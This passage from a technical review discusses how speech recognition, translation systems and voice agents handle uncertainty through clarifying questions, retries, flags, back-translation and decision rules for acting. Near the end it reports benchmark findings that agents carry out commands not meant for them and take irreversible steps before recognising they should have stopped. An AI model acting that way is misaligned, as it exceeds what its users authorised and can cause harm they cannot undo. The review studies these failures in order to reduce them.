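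Gains also shrink as the system asks more questions. *Recovering From Parser Failures*, an early experiment in speech translation, used questions to repair the system's analysis of what a speaker meant. Allowing up to 10 questions raised accuracy on speech from 52% to 64%, and allowing up to 25 raised it to 72%. On average, the first 10 questions allowed added about 1.2 percentage points each, and the next 15 added about half a point each.

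A recent system tries to ask speakers to repeat themselves only when repetition is likely to help. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) ran the same recogniser on recordings from distant microphones and from microphones close to each speaker. They trained a detector to find the words that would change if the sound were clearer. This training target leaves out errors that repetition wouldn't fix, such as confusions between words that sound the same. The system quotes the words on either side of the doubtful stretch and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model then edits only that stretch.

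Parashar and colleagues measured the burden on speakers as the number of interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for each repeated word. At a burden of 6, the system removed between 16% and 23% of the word errors in recorded meetings, depending on how the researchers simulated the replies. A burden of 6 could mean five interruptions a minute with four repeated words each, which few people in a meeting would tolerate.

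A language model that used the recogniser's five best transcripts removed 6% of the errors without asking any questions. Asking questions removed more errors only when the system asked at least about two per minute. It therefore makes sense to try automatic correction first and save questions for important words, such as doses and names.

The replies in this experiment came from the close microphones or from synthetic speech, so they always contained the right words. Real speakers may paraphrase or correct only part of the phrase. Even a perfect answer may not fix the error. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), which tests several rounds of questions, includes a case where the user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system still wrote "Zoe". In another case, a long statement about bank loans, the questions cut the word error rate from 41.0% to 2.4%.

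Parashar and colleagues also warn that people whose accents are rare in the training data may face more interruptions, although they haven't measured this.

### Trying another model

Sending the input to a second model doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can help only if the first model failed for a reason the second doesn't share. If a cough covers the word, for example, both models have to guess.

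Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2021), in *Interviewer-Candidate Role Play*, tested what kind of help makes a second attempt worthwhile. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If its confidence was below a threshold, it received help in four stages and abstained only if its confidence was still too low at the end. The table shows the largest improvement at each stage, measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve on unfamiliar kinds of text.

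| Help given after a low-confidence answer | Largest improvement |
|---|---|
| Rewordings of the same sentences | 2.29% |
| General facts about the words in them | 1.91% |
| Similar examples with answers | 54.88% |
| Many similar examples without answers | 72.02% |

Rewording the input barely helped, but examples of the unfamiliar text helped a great deal. If this carries over to translation, a second attempt at medieval shorthand should use a model that has seen similar manuscripts rather than the same model with reworded input.

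Yu (2026), in *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation*, describes a working system that retries automatically when translating long documents. It breaks each document into chunks and rejects a translation for any of these reasons:

- The connection fails or the output is empty.
- The model stops because it has reached its length limit or triggered a content filter.
- The output repeats the model's instructions or leaves a lot of the source untranslated.
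- Most of the chunk is missing.

The system holds back the first 64 characters of each attempt until it has checked them, which in one recorded case delayed the first visible text by about 1.5 seconds. If an attempt breaks off partway, the system keeps the complete paragraphs, and sometimes complete sentences, and passes the rest to the next model. It stops this process after six failures in a row without progress, or when time runs out. It then tries another language model chosen to cope with content filters, followed by up to two conventional translation services. The system labels any text that comes from these services.

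Without these limits, retries can multiply. In a replay of one sequence of failures, an older version made 104 requests to language models. It made 32 after Yu stopped it from using retired models and repeating failed attempts.

Yu added the check for missing text after a model returned one fluent paragraph in place of 30. The system accepted it, and the saved translation had 600 paragraphs while the source had 629. The check applies only to longer chunks, and it rejects a translation that has both fewer than 70% of the source's paragraphs and less than 15% of its characters, so it catches only extreme cases. If a translation is normally about as long as its source, one that drops half the paragraphs still has about 50% of the characters and passes.

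None of the checks tests whether the meaning is right. A translation with "fifty" instead of "fifteen" would pass them all, and so would an invented sentence in good English. The system also uses a complete translation from a weaker service rather than leave an unmarked gap. That may suit the informal and literary texts it mainly handles, but it is a poor rule for texts that give medication doses.

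Yu's evaluation shows that the software follows its own rules on a small set of hand-written cases. It doesn't measure translation quality or how often the checks catch real failures. Yu didn't train or test a policy for abstaining, but suggests a future experiment in which a system chooses whether to accept an output, retry, switch models, fall back or abstain.

### Whether people notice the flags

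The budget at the start of this section assumed a perfect reviewer. In the experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, people correcting transcripts removed only about half of the errors, whether or not the software underlined doubtful words. If the reviewer of the 150 flagged segments fixed only half of the 70 errors, 65 wrong segments would reach the reader. The score would drop from 700 to 525, which is lower than the score for leaving 150 gaps. A review is therefore worth paying for only if the reviewer can replay the sound, see the original page or ask someone who knows.

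When the software underlined few words, the odds that a participant changed a word were 2.64 times as high if it was underlined. When it underlined many, the odds were only 1.31 times as high, an increase that could be due to chance. Of the sixteen participants who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they ignored it after a while.

The flags also made no statistically significant difference to how participants rated the quality of the transcripts: 5.9 out of 7 with no underlining, 5.8 with a little and 5.4 with a lot. The transcripts had only about six errors per hundred words, so high ratings were reasonable. But the ratings do suggest that readers form a general impression from the fluent majority of the text, even when doubtful words are marked.

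Kuhn and colleagues also review earlier studies, which found similarly small effects. In one, highlighting slightly improved the accuracy of corrections to voicemail transcripts but didn't save time. Another found that marks could draw attention away from errors as well as towards them. This is especially risky when a detector misses many errors, because readers may assume that unmarked words are correct.

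Translation adds a difficulty because the sender often can't read the target language. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, studied this with physicians and translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. They compared quality estimation with back-translation, which translates the output back into the original language so the physician can compare it with what they wrote.

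Quality estimation helped physicians judge when to rely on a translation. Back-translation helped them detect more of the clinically harmful errors, many of which quality estimation alone missed. This is probably because a quality score indicates only that something may be wrong, whereas a back-translation that reads "after the meal" where the physician wrote "before" shows where the mistake is. Back-translation can also mislead, because the second translation may introduce an error or hide one in the first.

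For noisy speech, back-translation is useful mainly to the speaker. If the recogniser has turned a cough into *vor* ("before"), the nurse who said *nach* ("after") can see from a back-translation that the message is wrong. The patient can't, because the back-translation agrees with the translation. A system should therefore show the speaker the back-translation before sending the message, so that the speaker can correct it.

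Readers notice flags when they are rare, but there is little evidence that flagging doubtful words leads to fewer errors. Showing readers what the mistake might be seems to work better. Neither study tested marked gaps, which at least can't be mistaken for reliable text.

### When the output goes to an agent

A patient who reads "fifty (unclear)" can ring the clinic, but a software agent that receives the same text may order fifty. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, argue that voice agents now recognise speech much better than they decide what to do about it. They propose a separate step that decides, for each action the agent suggests, whether to carry it out, wait, ask or stay silent.

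The rule for acting is a version of Chow's rule in which the alternative is a question instead of a gap. If a right action is worth G, a wrong one costs C, and a question costs κ and always settles the matter, the agent should act only if

p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.85 for an action with C = 1 and 0.97 for an action with C = 10. The same transcript can therefore be reliable enough for reading out a weather forecast but not for sending a parcel.

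In this rule, p is the probability that the words are right, the speaker was talking to the agent, and the speaker has the authority to give the instruction. If these three conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, p is only about 0.86. High confidence in the transcript is therefore not enough to justify any high-stakes action.

Latif and colleagues tested this on recordings from smart glasses, some of which contained speech that wasn't meant for the assistant.

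| How the agent decided | Carried out speech not meant for it | Served valid requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts on its own | 41.2% | 88.4% |
| Threshold on transcript confidence | 36.5% | 79.0% |
| Best prompt telling the model when to stay silent | 19.4% | 84.7% |
| Separate decision step, judging from the transcript | 21.6% | 83.0% |
| Separate decision step, judging from the audio | 7.9% | 84.6% |

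The difference between the last two rows matters for any system that passes text to an agent. The same words can be a command or a remark to a friend, and the sound helps tell them apart. A translation loses this evidence unless the system passes it on separately, along with its confidence in the words.

The safer agent also asks questions in about a third of the recordings. The 84.6% result holds only if every question to a real user succeeds, and it falls to 79.0% if 80% do. Some questions go to people who weren't talking to the agent. If bothering one of them is as bad as a minor wrong action, the decision step does no better overall than the best prompt. The tests used fairly small open models, and no real users answered the questions.

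Latif and colleagues cite other researchers' results suggesting that stronger models alone don't solve the problem. AgentAbstain, a test for text agents, pairs each task with a slightly altered version that the agent should not carry out. The best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points more accurate when they should act than when they should abstain, and some took an irreversible step before detecting that they should have stopped. In another test, a voice model chose the right tool for 96% to 97% of ordinary commands, but stayed silent only 1% of the time when the same command came from a different speaker. Training on such cases raised this to 91.3%, though a model trained on one kind of mistake may not recognise another.

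Waiting can also prevent errors. If a speaker says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", an agent that acts at once uses the wrong number. In a simulation, agents that acted immediately made this mistake in 38.6% of high-risk requests containing a correction. Waiting for the end of the sentence before any high-risk action cut the rate to 2.4% and added an average of 0.44 seconds across all requests. A live translator has less freedom to wait because, as *Spatial Speech Translation* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) points out, long delays disrupt a conversation. An agent can show the translation immediately and delay only the action.

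When Latif and colleagues simulated actions with only two levels of risk, the best policy was to confirm every high-risk action, provided the agent also checked who was speaking and to whom. For a translated dose, a system following this policy would ask "fifteen or fifty?" before ordering anything, even when the transcript looks certain.
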